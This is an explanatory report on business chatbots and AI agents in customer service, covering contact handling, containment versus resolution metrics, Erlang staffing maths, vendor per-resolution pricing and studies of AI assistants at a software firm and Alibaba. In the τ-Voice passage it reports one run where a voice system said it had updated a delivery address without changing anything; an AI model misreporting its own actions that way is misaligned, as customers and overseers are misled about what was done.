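# Business chatbots, customer service jobs and AI adoption in small and medium-sized firms

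## What are business chatbots, and how is customer service work organised?

A business chatbot is software that talks with a firm's customers on its behalf, by text or voice. Customers may reach it through a chat window on a website, a messaging app or a telephone line. It mostly handles routine requests about delivery dates, opening hours, lost passwords, returns and bookings. Some chatbots only give information, while those called AI agents can also act in the firm's systems, for example by issuing a refund or changing an order. Call centres have long called their human staff "agents" too, so "service worker" is the clearer name for a person who answers customers.

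Firms receive the same questions many times a day and have tried to automate the answers since the first telephone menus. Language models, programs that learn from large amounts of text and can write their own replies, have widened the range of questions that software can handle. The effect on costs, sales and jobs depends on what happens to each contact, meaning one customer enquiry by phone, chat, email or message.

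### The path of a contact

Suppose a customer ordered boots from an online shop nine days ago and types "where is my order?" into the shop's chat window. The shop's software opens a case, a record of the messages and each step that follows. The chatbot has to establish who is writing before it can discuss the parcel, so it asks for an order number and email address unless the customer has already logged in. It then looks up the dispatch date in the shop's system and the last scan in the carrier's tracking system. If the parcel is in a depot two towns away, the chatbot gives the expected delivery date, the customer leaves and the case closes.

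The case is harder if the parcel is marked as delivered but the customer has no boots. Someone has to ask whether a neighbour has the parcel, perhaps open a claim with the carrier, and decide whether to send a second pair. A chatbot that cannot do this transfers the customer to a service worker. The case joins a queue, and the worker who takes it should see the conversation so far, so that the customer does not have to start again. The worker orders the replacement, notes the reason and closes the case. If the customer writes again a week later because the second pair has not arrived either, many systems open a new case and leave the first one marked as closed.

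In a survey of 3,566 customers by the research firm Gartner in February and March 2026, half said that generative AI made their dealings with companies easier, but 87% called an option to reach a human essential (Davison, 2026, *If GenAI provides support, customers want access to a human*). Only 27% would try a chatbot again after a bad experience, according to the same survey (Gibson, 2026, *Customers are not forgiving of chatbots after a negative experience*). From 1 January 2027, businesses in California must try to connect customers who are stuck with a chatbot to a person within 15 minutes, or call them back, according to *California Puts a 15-Minute Clock on AI Customer Service Handoffs* (PYMNTS, 2026).

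### How each type of chatbot handles the enquiry

**Scripted menus**, the oldest systems, offer fixed choices, such as "press 2 for orders" or a row of buttons in a chat window. Staff write every branch in advance. A menu can take an order number from the keypad and read out the delivery date, the same way every time. But unless staff foresaw the problem, it has no branch for a customer who never received a parcel that the carrier marked as delivered.

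**Intent classifiers** let customers write freely. A statistical model, trained on past messages that people sorted by hand, assigns each new message to one of a fixed list of purposes, such as "order status" or "return". The purpose then triggers a reply or short script that staff wrote beforehand. "Where are my boots?" and "still no parcel" can both lead to the order lookup. A message such as "still nothing, and I'm moving house on Friday" is harder to handle because it contains two requests and the classifier may pick up only one.

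**Language-model chatbots that retrieve documents** search the firm's help pages and policies for relevant passages and use a language model to write an answer from them. They can cope with unusual wording and follow-up questions. If they only have access to documents, they can tell a customer that delivery normally takes three to five days, but they cannot find that customer's parcel. They may also state something that the documents do not support.

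**Voice systems.** A voice system has to recognise speech before it can do any of the above, and it has to handle pauses, interruptions and background noise. Names and email addresses are particularly difficult. *τ-Voice* (Ray, Dhandhania and colleagues, 2026) tested voice products from Google, OpenAI and xAI on 278 simulated service tasks in retail, air travel and telecoms. A text model, GPT-5, completed 85% of the tasks. The voice systems completed 31–51% with clean audio and 26–38% with noise, varied accents and interruptions. They often failed at the identity check, even when the simulated caller spelled the name letter by letter, and could not proceed without it. In one run, the system said it had updated a delivery address when it had changed nothing.

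Those scores were soon out of date. Sierra, which sells AI agents for customer service, built the test. According to a summary of its results in ZenML's *LLMOps database* (2026), the best voice score rose from 30% in August 2025 to 67% in April 2026, which is 79% of what text systems achieve.

An **AI agent** combines a language model with tools, which are functions in the firm's own software that the model can call. The model calls a tool, reads the result and chooses the next step. *Building Customer Support AI Agents at 100M-User Scale* (Gupta, Pacheco and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent at Nubank, a digital bank with more than 100 million users, that handles an enquiry similar to the one about the boots, "Where is my card?" Its three tools fetch the customer's profile, check the delivery and order a replacement card.

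The bank turned the written procedure for its human staff into a routine for the software. The software agent greets the customer, retrieves the tracking data and compares them with the expected dates. It then asks questions that depend on the address, such as whether there is a concierge, and offers a new card if nothing else helps. Language models sometimes repeat an action after an error, so the engineers made every action safe to repeat; otherwise a customer might receive two cards. The agent transfers the conversation, with its full context, when the situation falls outside the routine, when data fail to load or when confidence in the reply is low.

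The first version of Nubank's chatbot could only retrieve documents and transfer customers to a human. Later versions could also take actions, and the share of customers who solved their problem without a human rose by 29 percentage points. Customer satisfaction rose by 37 points on a scale that subtracts the percentage of critics from the percentage of enthusiasts, but it stayed 10 points below the score of the bank's expert staff. These figures come from tests on real customers, so they are stronger evidence than most company figures. However, the versions differed in many ways besides their tools, so the 29-point rise can't be credited solely to the ability to take actions. An AI agent is also limited to the tools and permissions that the firm gives it. For example, it cannot search a depot, and Nubank does not let its agents make unconstrained decisions about credit.

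### Replacing a worker on a contact, or assisting one

The same technology can serve customers directly or help the workers who serve them. Amazon Web Services (AWS), which sells call-centre software called Amazon Connect, announced both uses on 30 November 2025. AWS's *Amazon Connect introduces agentic self-service* (2025) describes an AI agent that greets a caller by name, looks up the order and processes the refund itself. AWS's *Amazon Connect enhances its agent assistance capabilities* (2025) describes software that pulls up the order history, calculates the refund and starts the return for a service worker who is dealing with the customer.

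When software handles a contact without a human, it takes none of a worker's time unless the customer comes back, but any mistake goes straight to the customer. When staff use an AI assistant, every contact still needs a worker. The assistant may shorten handle time, the working time a service worker spends on one contact, and the worker has a chance to catch an error before it does harm.

L'Oréal, the cosmetics company, uses both. Its advisers now type a prompt to issue a discount code, instead of clicking through about 15 screens over 10 minutes. Shoppers at two of its brands can track orders with AI. The tools cut case handling time by 64%, according to PYMNTS's *L’Oréal Cuts Customer Service Time 64% With AI* (2026).

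### What firms measure

Firms that buy chatbots often judge them by the containment rate, which is the share of contacts that end with the chatbot and never reach a human. The resolution rate is the share of contacts in which the customer's problem was solved. The two rates can differ widely because some customers leave after giving up. Fini's *Chatbot containment rate*, a guide from a chatbot seller, notes that firms frequently count customers who leave silently as contained by default.

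Imagine that 1,000 customers open a chat in one week, with the following (invented) results.

| How the contact ends | Contacts | Contained | Solved |
|---|---:|---|---|
| The chatbot gives a correct answer or completes the action | 300 | Yes | Yes |
| The customer leaves without an answer | 250 | Yes | No |
| The customer accepts a wrong answer and phones three days later | 180 | Yes | No |
| The chatbot transfers the customer, and a service worker solves the problem | 230 | No | Yes |
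| The chatbot transfers the customer, and the problem remains | 40 | No | No |

The chatbot contained 730 of the 1,000 contacts, a containment rate of 73%. It solved 300 problems, which is 30% of all contacts and 41% of those it contained. Service workers solved another 230, so the firm's resolution rate is 53%. The firm will also receive 180 telephone calls that are not counted in its chat statistics, and these calls affect how many staff it can spare.

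A stricter definition can still count unsolved problems as contained. Decagon's *What is chatbot containment rate*, another seller's guide, describes a conservative version that counts a chat as contained only if the customer confirms that the problem is solved or contacts no human within a set time, typically 24 hours. The 180 customers in the table would still count because they waited three days, as would the 250 who gave up, if they contacted no human for a day. The containment rate can also be too low, because a customer who receives a correct answer but still asks for a person counts as a transfer.

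Nubank reports a "self-service rate", which *Screen Before You Serve* (Alcobaça, Rossell and colleagues, 2026) defines as the share of sessions in which users completed the case without asking for human support. This comes closer to measuring resolution, but it depends heavily on how the firm decides that a case is complete. Gupta and colleagues point out that a firm can usually raise satisfaction with its chatbot by sending hard cases and frustrated customers to humans, which lowers the self-service rate, so it helps to look at both numbers. When Nubank changed the language model behind its card agent, self-service rose by 8.8 percentage points in a live test, with no statistically significant change in satisfaction. The bank published these changes but not the self-service rate itself.

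### The people who do the work

Customer service workers handle complaints, process orders and answer questions in nearly every industry, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Customer Service Representatives*. In the United States, they typically need a high school diploma and learn the job through brief training. Their median pay was $44,770 a year in 2025, compared with $50,980 for all occupations, according to the Bureau's *Occupations with the largest job declines*. Retail salespersons earned $35,410 and cashiers $32,880.

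Call centres have long had high attrition, meaning that many workers leave voluntarily. This is expensive because firms must keep recruiting and training new staff, but it also lets them shrink without layoffs by not replacing people who leave.

Some firms keep customer service in-house to set themselves apart from competitors, particularly for complex enquiries. Others contract it out to call centres that combine sales and service, according to Truity's careers page *Customer Service Representative*. The contractor may be in another country. When the work is contracted out, the firm that installs the chatbot does not employ the service workers, so a fall in customer contacts may lead to a smaller contract but no job cuts at that firm.

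Many small firms have no dedicated customer service workers. In a bakery with six staff, the owner may answer messages before opening time and a shop assistant may answer the telephone between customers. Twenty enquiries a day at three minutes each add up to an hour of work, spread across the day and several people. The assistant would normally appear in official statistics as a retail worker. A chatbot could take over all of this work without removing a job, and it could also answer enquiries at night.

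The European Union defines small and medium-sized firms as those with fewer than 250 employees, subject to limits on turnover or assets. Firms with fewer than 50 employees are small, and those with fewer than 10 are micro-enterprises. American researchers commonly use a limit of 500 employees, although the federal Small Business Administration sets different limits for different industries. An American "small business" can therefore be a large company by European standards, and American and European adoption figures often cover different sets of firms.

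### What AI agents can do at the end of 2026

Firms can now buy software that takes calls, finds orders and pays refunds. AWS added three more capabilities to its range on 30 November 2026, according to PYMNTS's *AWS Launches AI Agents That Predict Returns and Process Refunds* (2026). Siemens, an engineering group and AWS customer, has replaced its telephone menus with AI agents that handle 90% of calls autonomously, according to AWS's *Amazon Connect Family Monthly Newsletter* (2026). This figure comes from the seller and is closer to a measure of containment than of resolution.

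The best models complete most routine tasks in text-based tests. The best-known test, τ-bench, includes 115 retail tasks such as changing an order or returning goods. A model passes a task only if the database ends in exactly the right state and its replies contain all the necessary information (*Lost in Simulation*, 2026). Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest retail score in August 2026, at 91.9%, according to *tau-bench Retail* (2026) on AnotherWrapper, a site that collects such results. Another language model plays the customer in these tests, and *Lost in Simulation* argues that simulated customers are unreliable stand-ins for real ones.

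AI agents can also reach the right outcome without following the required procedure. In *CXBench*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave seven models 120 tasks in six regulated fields, including banking, insurance and healthcare. In one task, about a disputed bank payment, an agent can file the dispute correctly but fail to tell the customer that the bank needs written confirmation, a notice that American rules require in such cases. The models reached the right outcome in 69% of runs, but they also met every procedural requirement in only 14%. In banking, the two figures were 94% and 6%.

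A run failed if it missed a single requirement. A language model did part of the grading and agreed with a human expert on 88% of the conversations that the researchers used to develop the grader. None of the seven models is among the strongest of late 2026, so the gap may have narrowed since.

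## How does automating some contacts change staffing and cost?

A chatbot that resolves 40% of contacts without a human rarely lets a firm cut 40% of its service workers, because it tends to handle the short, routine contacts and leave the long ones to staff. A service desk also needs spare staff to keep waits short, and that need shrinks more slowly than the workload. A small firm may not be able to cut any staff.

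### From contacts to staff

The workload of a service desk is the number of contacts per hour multiplied by the handle time. If 200 customers an hour each need six minutes, they create 1,200 minutes, or 20 hours, of work every hour, enough to occupy 20 people working without a pause. Telephone engineers call this a load of 20 erlangs, after Agner Krarup Erlang, who worked out the mathematics of telephone queues.

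Twenty workers would not be enough, however. Customers arrive at random, so some minutes bring several at once, and a desk without slack never catches up. The Erlang C formula gives the probability that a customer has to wait, for a load A and a number of workers N:

P(wait) = X ÷ (1 + A + A²/2! + … + Aᴺ⁻¹/(N−1)! + X), where X = (Aᴺ/N!) × N/(N − A)

Here N! means N × (N−1) × … × 1, and N must be larger than A. Of the customers who wait, the share still waiting after time t is e^(−(N − A) × t/h), where h is the handle time.

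A small desk that receives ten contacts an hour, each taking six minutes, has a load of 1. With three workers, X is 1/6 × 3/2, or 0.25, and the other terms add up to 1 + 1 + 0.5 = 2.5. The probability of waiting is therefore 0.25 ÷ 2.75, or 9%. About nine in ten customers who wait are still waiting after 20 seconds. They make up 8% of all customers, so the desk answers 92% within 20 seconds. With two workers, it would answer only 68%.

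Managers have long used such formulas to plan rosters. Koole and Mandelbaum (2002), in *Queueing Models of Call Centers*, describe queueing models as standard tools for this, but add that real call centres have features at the limits of what the theory can handle. Erlang C assumes that every customer waits until answered. In the call-centre simulator in *RehearsalBench* (2026), callers have limited patience, and some who hang up call again. Where many callers hang up, Erlang C usually overstates the staff a firm needs.

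### A large desk and a small one

If the large desk, with its 200 contacts an hour, aims to answer 80% of customers within 20 seconds, it needs 25 workers. Suppose the firm then installs a chatbot that handles 40% of contacts without passing them to staff. The other 120 are harder and take staff 7.2 minutes each on average, so the workload falls by 28%, from 20 to 14.4 hours of work per hour.

The drop is smaller than 40% because the chatbot took the quicker contacts. If all 200 contacts averaged six minutes and the remaining 120 average 7.2, the 80 that the chatbot took must have averaged 4.2. *The Last Human Gate* (2026), a paper on automating reviews inside organisations, makes the more general point that a high success rate on routine cases does not show whether the remaining cases cost more than average.

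| Desk | Contacts reaching staff per hour | Handle time (minutes) | Load | Workers needed | Answered within 20 seconds |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Large, no chatbot | 200 | 6.0 | 20.0 | 25 | 84% |
| Large, chatbot contains 40% | 120 | 7.2 | 14.4 | 19 | 85% |
| Small, no chatbot | 10 | 6.0 | 1.0 | 3 | 92% |
| Small, chatbot contains 40% | 6 | 7.2 | 0.72 | 2 | 82% |

Each row shows the fewest workers who can meet the target. The large desk needs 25 workers on duty before the chatbot and 19 after it, a fall of six, or 24%. With one worker fewer, it would answer only 76% of contacts in time in either case.

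The small desk's saving is bigger, at one worker out of three, but it would disappear if the chatbot handled slightly fewer contacts. If the chatbot handled 30% of contacts without staff instead of 40%, two workers would answer only about 79% of customers in time, so the firm would still need three. The firm can't have 2.4 people working at a given moment, so the chatbot saves either a whole position or nothing. The firm can partly get around this by giving staff other work between contacts, or by cutting a position only in quiet hours.

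Small desks also need more spare staff in proportion to their load. The usual rule is that spare staff should grow with the square root of the load, and *Liability Sharing and Staffing in AI-Assisted Online Medical Consultation* (2026) traces the underlying idea to Halfin and Whitt in 1981. The large desk has five spare workers for a load of 20, about 1.1 times the square root of 20. The same multiple, rounded up to whole people, gives the right answer for all four rows of the table. The rule also explains why the large desk's staff falls by less than its load, because when the load falls by 28%, its square root falls by only 15%.

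If the large desk had no chatbot but gave its staff an AI assistant that cut handle time from six minutes to five, it would need 21 workers instead of 25. Experiments have measured how much time these assistants save.

### What can shrink the saving

If a quarter of the 80 contained customers at the large desk get a wrong answer and later reach a worker, and each of these repeat contacts takes 7.2 minutes, the load rises from 14.4 to 16.8. The desk then needs 22 workers, which halves the saving.

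Extra enquiries can come from customers who would not bother to telephone but will type a question at midnight. If total enquiries rose by 10% with the same mix of easy and hard ones, the desk would need 20 workers instead of 19. Direct evidence on the size of this effect is thin. Dada, Hathaway and Kagan (2026), in *Customer Service Operations*, include it in a mathematical model where customers choose the chatbot, a human or neither, based on the service on offer. In their numerical examples, adding a chatbot does not necessarily reduce staffing. The firm may instead let its workers spend longer on each problem before passing it to a more expensive expert, which improves service.

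Somebody also has to check the chatbot's work. If a worker reads one in ten of the conversations the chatbot handles alone and spends three minutes on each, the large desk needs 24 minutes of checking an hour, or 0.4 of a position. Workers can do this in quiet periods, so the firm needs no spare capacity for it, but the work remains as the chatbot improves unless the firm decides to read less.

Even when a firm needs fewer staff, it may make the whole reduction through attrition. If 30% of the large desk's workers leave each year and the firm does not replace them, the desk shrinks from 25 workers to 19 in about ten months, and the reduction does not appear in layoff statistics. Firms that have reported cuts have used both layoffs and attrition.

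### What a contact costs in pay

The median wage for American customer service representatives is $44,770 a year, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, or $21.52 an hour for someone who works 40 hours a week all year. At that rate, a six-minute contact costs $2.15 in wages. But workers at the large desk are busy only 80% of the time, and paying them for the other 20% raises the cost to about $2.70 per contact. At the small desk, three people handle ten contacts an hour, which costs about $6.50 per contact unless they do other useful work in between.

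*Telephone Call Centers* (Gans, Koole and Mandelbaum, 2003) reported that the best large call centres could keep workers busy 90–95% of the time and still answer about half of their callers immediately. With workers that busy, six minutes of handling calls costs between $2.27 and $2.39.

These figures leave out benefits, managers, software and office space. Gans and colleagues put capacity costs, mainly staff, at 60–70% of a typical call centre's operating expenses. If pay alone made up that share, the full cost of a contact at the large desk would be roughly $3.80 to $4.50. Staff costs also include benefits, so the full cost could be higher. A firm cannot save all of it by automating a contact, because expenses such as rent stay the same.

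When the large desk cuts six workers, it saves $129 an hour in pay, or $1.61 for each of the 80 contained contacts. Counting wages alone, this is the most the firm could pay per contained contact without losing money. A chatbot's price should therefore be compared with $1.61, not with the $2.70 average.

### What suppliers charge

Many suppliers now charge for each problem their AI agent resolves. Prices appear in Fin's *Get the #1 AI Agent*, a HubSpot pricing announcement, Salesforce's *Agentforce Pricing* and Zendesk's *Plans and pricing*. The last column below applies these prices to the large desk, assuming the firm pays for all 80 contained contacts each hour and saves $129 in wages.

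| Supplier | List price | What the firm pays for | Net saving per hour |
|---|---:|---|---:|
| HubSpot | $0.50 | A resolved conversation | $89 |
| Fin | $0.99 | An outcome, usually a conversation after which the customer asks for no more help | $50 |
| Zendesk, bought in advance | $1.50 | An automated resolution | $9 |
| Zendesk, pay as you go | $2.00 | An automated resolution | –$31 |
| Salesforce | $2.00 | A conversation or a resolution, depending on the contract | –$31 |

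The firm's bill depends on what counts as resolved. Fin counts a conversation as resolved if the customer doesn't ask for more help after its last answer. In the invented week of 1,000 chats above, the chatbot contained 730 contacts and solved 300. Fin could bill for up to 730 of them, because customers who give up silently also don't ask for more help. If it billed for all 730, the firm would pay $2.41 for each problem solved. The definition seems to have loosened since Fin launched in 2023. At launch, Fin charged the same 99 cents, but only when a customer confirmed that the answer had resolved the issue, according to Stripe's *Intercom on the evolution of value-based pricing for AI agents like Fin*. (Intercom is Fin's former name.)

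Zendesk has moved in the other direction and, since 18 May 2026, has billed only for "verified" resolutions, in which a language model checks the conversation and confirms that the customer got what they asked for, according to *How Much Does Zendesk AI Cost in 2026?* (Abbas, 2026). Abbas works for a competitor, Macha, but took the prices from Zendesk's site in September. Zendesk doesn't charge for contacts that end without a confirmed solution, but it has started counting them in the automated resolution rate it shows its customers. If the check sorted the invented week's chats perfectly, the reported rate would rise from 30% to 73% even though the number of problems solved stayed the same.

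Salesforce also sells credits for individual actions. In its example, an AI agent checks a customer's email address and looks up an order, two actions that cost $0.20 in total. The same lookup costs $2 if the firm pays per conversation. A firm with many simple enquiries would save a lot with credits, but it pays for each action even if the agent doesn't solve the problem.

Firms also face other costs. Fin charges nothing for set-up but sells quality monitoring from $99 a month. HubSpot's agent requires a plan of at least $90 per user a month and an onboarding fee of $1,500 to $3,500, according to *HubSpot Breeze AI Pricing Explained* (2026) by My AskAI, another competitor. For large firms, Clark's *Will AI Cost More Than Offshore Human Agents in Customer Service?* adds the cost of software to coordinate the models, systems to retrieve documents, and controls over what the AI may do. A custom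 system has a different cost structure. Dada and colleagues interviewed managers at BlackBeltHelp, a service contractor for universities, who said that clients pay a fixed sum to develop and train a chatbot and almost nothing per enquiry, which suits clients with many enquiries.

### When does a small firm break even?

Consider a small online shop whose staff answer customers between other jobs. The chatbot resolves the easier enquiries, which would have taken 4.2 minutes each, so every resolution frees $1.51 of paid time at the median wage. Someone spends four hours a month correcting help pages and reading conversations, which costs $86. The break-even volume is the fixed monthly cost divided by the gain per resolution:

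break-even volume = fixed monthly cost ÷ (value of staff time saved – price per resolution)

With Fin, the shop gains 52 cents per resolution and needs 167 resolutions a month. If the chatbot resolves 40% of enquiries, the shop needs about 420 enquiries a month, or 14 a day.

| Option | Fixed cost per month | Gain per resolution | Break-even resolutions per month | Enquiries needed at 40% resolved |
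|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Fin | $86 | $0.52 | 167 | 418 |
| Fin with quality monitoring | $185 | $0.52 | 359 | 898 |
| HubSpot, $1,500 onboarding | $239 | $1.01 | 238 | 595 |
| HubSpot, $3,500 onboarding | $322 | $1.01 | 320 | 800 |

The HubSpot rows include one user's plan and spread the onboarding fee over two years. A shop that already pays for the plan and onboarding would break even at 86 resolutions. The Fin rows assume the shop already has help-desk software. At Zendesk's price of $1.50, the shop gains less than a cent per resolution, so no realistic volume covers the upkeep.

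Whether Fin saves money depends heavily on wages and handle times. If benefits add 30% to the cost of each working hour, the break-even falls from 167 resolutions to 116. But at the six-person bakery described above, a typical enquiry takes three minutes. A shop assistant on the median American retail wage earns 85 cents in that time, so a 99-cent resolution costs more than the work it replaces, at any volume.

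All of this assumes that staff have something useful to do with the time saved. If an assistant just waits for the next customer, the shop pays for both the assistant and the chatbot. A firm with three people on a dedicated desk can gain much more if it actually cuts to two, because it saves $21.52 an hour in pay and spends $3.96 on four Fin resolutions. For many small firms, the better reason to buy a chatbot may be sales to customers who would otherwise get no answer at night, which this calculation excludes.

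### Will the price rise or fall?

Gartner (2026) predicts that the cost per resolution for generative AI will exceed $3 by 2030, more than many offshore service workers cost. It gives three reasons. Data centres are becoming more expensive, AI suppliers will stop subsidising growth and try to make a profit, and firms will use AI for more complex problems, which require more computing and expensive specialists. Gartner also expects that by 2028, laws guaranteeing access to a human will raise the volume of contacts staff handle by 30%. The large desk would then handle 36 more contacts an hour and need 22 workers instead of 19, even if all the extra contacts were easy ones of 4.2 minutes.

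At $3 per resolution, and counting only wages, the large desk would lose money on every contact it automated. The small desk would still gain if it cut a position, because it would save $5.38 in pay per contained contact.

In Customer Service Manager's *Gartner's AI Cost Prediction Is Wrong*, an executive at a service supplier disputes Gartner's $3 forecast. The executive blames contracts that charge by consumption, under which firms use far more than they expect, rather than the technology. Gartner has also forecast, much more optimistically, that AI agents will handle 80% of routine enquiries by 2029 and could cut operating costs by 30%, according to BriefGlance's *Zendesk Bets on AI Workforce with New Pay-for-Resolution Model*. The two forecasts don't strictly contradict each other, since $3 is still less than the full cost of many American contacts. But when Gartner announced the $3 figure,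 it also said that most organisations will give up trying to cut costs through automation, which is hard to reconcile with a 30% saving.

List prices have not risen. Fin's has been 99 cents since 2023, and Zendesk's two rates were the same in September 2026 as in early 2025. HubSpot cut its price in April 2026, from $1.00 for any conversation to $0.50 for a resolved one. At the 65% resolution rate HubSpot reports, the old price came to $1.54 per resolved conversation, so the cut was about two thirds. These prices may be below cost, as Gartner suspects, and suppliers can change them. Zendesk's customers will move to new rates when their contracts come up for renewal, and Zendesk tells them to ask its sales staff for those rates. Competition may also weaken, since Salesforce (2026) agreed in June to buy Fin for about $3.6 billion.

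### What economic theory predicts for jobs

Economists often treat a job as a bundle of tasks, which firms assign to workers or machines depending on cost and quality. *Cheaper AI, More Informality?* (2026) summarises Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo's version of this model, in which automation has two opposing effects on the demand for workers. The displacement effect reduces demand as machines take over workers' tasks. The productivity effect raises it, because cheaper production lets firms produce more and creates new tasks that people do better than machines.

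At the large desk, displacement removes 5.6 of the 20 hours of work that arrive each hour. To bring the load back to 20, total enquiries would have to rise by 39%, to 278 an hour. Lower prices are unlikely to cause that large a rise in most shops. If one order in five leads to a contact that costs $2.70, service adds an average of 54 cents to the cost of each order, so even free service would make a $150 pair of boots only 0.4% cheaper. Demand for service could grow more if customers ask more questions once answers are instant, or if the firm offers help it could not afford before, such as advice on fit before a purchase.

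Automation and employment have grown together in call centres before. Gans and colleagues reported that telephone menus fully handled roughly 80% of customer calls at many banks. They also cited an estimate that American call centres employed 1.55 million service workers in 1999, and that this number was growing by more than 8% a year. The menus did not necessarily create these jobs, since firms were moving sales and service to the telephone at the time, and employment might have grown faster without menus.

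The productivity effect can also be too small to matter. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) describes "so-so automation", in which machines are only marginally better than people at a task. At Zendesk's advance price of $1.50, for example, the firm with the large desk cuts six positions and saves $9 an hour, less than 2% of its original wage bill. At HubSpot's price, it cuts the same six positions and saves $89 an hour, which it could spend on lower prices, longer opening hours or other staff. Only the cheaper chatbot leaves much money to create demand for work elsewhere.

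The remaining source of jobs is new tasks, such as writing the chatbot's routines, correcting the help pages and investigating its mistakes. Such new work has been very important over long periods. *Cheaper AI, More Informality?* cites research by David Autor and colleagues which found that most people now work in occupations that did not exist in 1940. But it also cites an estimate by Acemoglu and Restrepo that, in American local labour markets, one more industrial robot per thousand workers lowered the share of people in work by 0.2 percentage points and wages by 0.42%. At the large desk, checking conversations adds 0.4 of a position, while six are lost, and the new work may go to a software supplier's staff in another city.

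The theory therefore does not predict whether employment will rise or fall. *The Human-AI Substitution Principle* (2026) notes that nobody can infer the net effect on jobs and wages from a machine's productivity alone. The answer also depends on which jobs one counts. A retailer that saves money on customer service may hire more warehouse staff, so its total employment could stay the same while the number of service workers falls.

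## Do AI assistants make human service workers more productive?

An AI assistant for staff can reduce the number of workers a firm needs only if each one handles more customer contacts. Results from the two largest studies in working service departments differed widely. At an American software company, workers with an assistant resolved 15% more problems per hour. At Alibaba, the Chinese e-commerce group, workers given one finished their chats 1.1% faster.

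### Technical support at a software company

*Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2023; published in the Quarterly Journal of Economics in 2025) followed 5,172 customer service workers through 3 million chats at a company that sells business software to small and medium-sized American firms. The workers, most of them in the Philippines, answered those firms' technical questions. Chats averaged about 40 minutes, much of it spent diagnosing the problem.

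The assistant read the conversation live, suggested replies and linked to pages of the company's technical documentation. Only the worker could see its output. An outside supplier had adapted GPT-3, an OpenAI language model, by training it on past chats labelled by length, whether they solved the problem and whether they came from one of the company's best workers. The software could therefore learn habits that nobody had written down, such as asking more questions before diagnosing the problem.

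The company introduced this tool mainly between autumn 2020 and early 2021, about two years before ChatGPT came out.

Two of the supplier's employees ran all the training sessions, and the company had paid for a limited number of licences. Members of the same team therefore got access in different months, and many never did. Brynjolfsson and colleagues used difference-in-differences, comparing the change in each worker's results after getting access with the change over the same months among workers without it.

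| Measure | Before access | Change with access |
|---|---:|---:|
| Problems resolved per hour | 1.97 | +0.30 (15%) |
| Handle time | 43 minutes | –3.7 minutes (8.5%) |
| Chats handled per hour | 2.4 | +0.37 (15%) |
| Resolution rate | 82% | +1.3 points, not statistically significant |
| Customer satisfaction (critics subtracted from enthusiasts) | 80 | –0.1, not statistically significant |

Managers chose who went to which training session, so this was not a full experiment. If they sent workers who were about to improve anyway, the estimate would be too high. The company ran a small randomised pilot with about 50 workers in August 2020, but the researchers didn't know who was in the control group. They could only compare the 22 workers who received the tool with all other colleagues, and the effects were similar to the main ones. They also ran the analysis using the date when a worker's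 team first got access, which managers could less easily match to one person's performance. The estimated gain was then 0.55 problems per hour instead of 0.30. The assistant almost certainly helped, but the 15% estimate is less precise than it looks.

### Who gained, and what they learned

Brynjolfsson and colleagues ranked workers by their speed, resolution rate and customer satisfaction before they got the AI assistant. With it, the lowest fifth resolved 36% more problems per hour, while the top fifth resolved no more than before. Workers in their first month also resolved 0.7 more problems per hour, while those with more than a year in the job did not improve.

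New workers started at about 1.8 resolutions per hour. Those without the assistant took eight to ten months to reach 2.5. Those who had it from the start reached 2.5 in two months and were above 3 after five months.

Among the best workers, resolution rates and customer satisfaction fell slightly. The suggestions may have distracted them, or the workers may have accepted adequate replies when they could have written better ones. They followed more of the suggestions over time, even though they gained little from them. This could become a problem for the software's supplier too, because the supplier trains later versions on the best workers' chats.

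Workers who are faster with an AI assistant may simply be copying its suggestions rather than learning from them. Occasional software failures offered a way to test this. In one case, an engineer crashed the system while testing how much traffic it could handle, and nearly all chats went without suggestions. During such outages, workers who had used the assistant for a month were barely faster than before they had it, but after three months they were clearly faster. The improvement came from workers who had followed many suggestions in their first month, while those who had mostly ignored them were no faster.

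The estimated time savings were larger during outages of the AI tool (15–25%) than at normal times (10–15%). The savings during outages suggest that workers had learned from the tool, but outages were rare and did not happen at random. Workers are unlikely to do better without the tool than with it, so the chats during outages probably differed in some way.

The assistant was most useful for moderately unusual problems. It shortened chats about payroll and account access, which made up half of the total, by about 10%, compared with 14% for fairly rare topics and 11% for the rarest. Even new workers know how to handle common problems such as resetting a password, and the software had few examples of the rarest problems to learn from. If a chatbot handles the routine enquiries, staff may be left with those where an assistant helps more.

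### Customers' manner and attrition

Customers were also nicer to workers who had the assistant. Brynjolfsson and colleagues used a language model to score the tone of customers' messages from –1 to 1. The average rose from 0.14 by 0.18, or half a standard deviation. Requests to speak to a manager fell by almost a quarter. The supplier had trained the assistant to favour empathetic replies, and workers' English became more fluent, particularly in the Philippines.

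Attrition among workers with less than six months in the job was about 10 percentage points lower with the assistant, compared with a usual rate of 25%. The evidence for this result is weaker than for the others because a worker leaves only once, so the same person can't be compared before and after. The company may also have given licences to people it expected to stay. If the effect is real, it would save firms money, since industry estimates put the cost of losing a worker at $10,000 to $20,000. It would also slow job cuts at any firm that planned to shrink through attrition.

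### Refunds and exchanges at Alibaba

*Generative AI in Action* (Ni, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports on an experiment at Taobao, Alibaba's main shopping site, with 5,940 service workers who had all been in the job for less than a year. They handled refunds, exchanges, repairs and shipping fees for customers whose problem a simpler chatbot had not solved. Alibaba randomly chose 2,895 of them to have an AI assistant from 23 January to 19 February 2024, while the other 3,045 carried on as before.

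The assistant used Alibaba's own Qwen language models. Near the start of a chat, it offered one line describing the customer's apparent problem and another proposing a next step, such as speeding up an exchange. The worker could send these with one click, edit them or ignore them. Workers in both groups could also search a library of standard replies, so the experiment measures the assistant's effect beyond that of the library.

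| Measure | Average | Effect of access | Effect of use |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Time to identify the issue | 36 seconds | –7.9% | –27.6% |
| Chat duration | 466 seconds | –1.1% | –4.1% |
| Customer rating, from 1 to 5 | 3.46 | +0.042 | +0.184 |
| Ratings of 1 or 2 | 35% | –1.2 points | –5.4 points |
| Repeat contact within three days | 38% | No change | No change |

Access to the AI assistant saved about three seconds in identifying the issue and five seconds over the whole chat. Customers were slightly happier, but just as many came back with the same problem. With this many chats, a change of even half a percentage point in repeat contacts would probably have been detected. Ni and colleagues explain that Alibaba's procedures determine what a worker may offer, and those procedures stayed the same, so a customer who could not get a refund before still could not get one.

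### The effect of access and the effect of use

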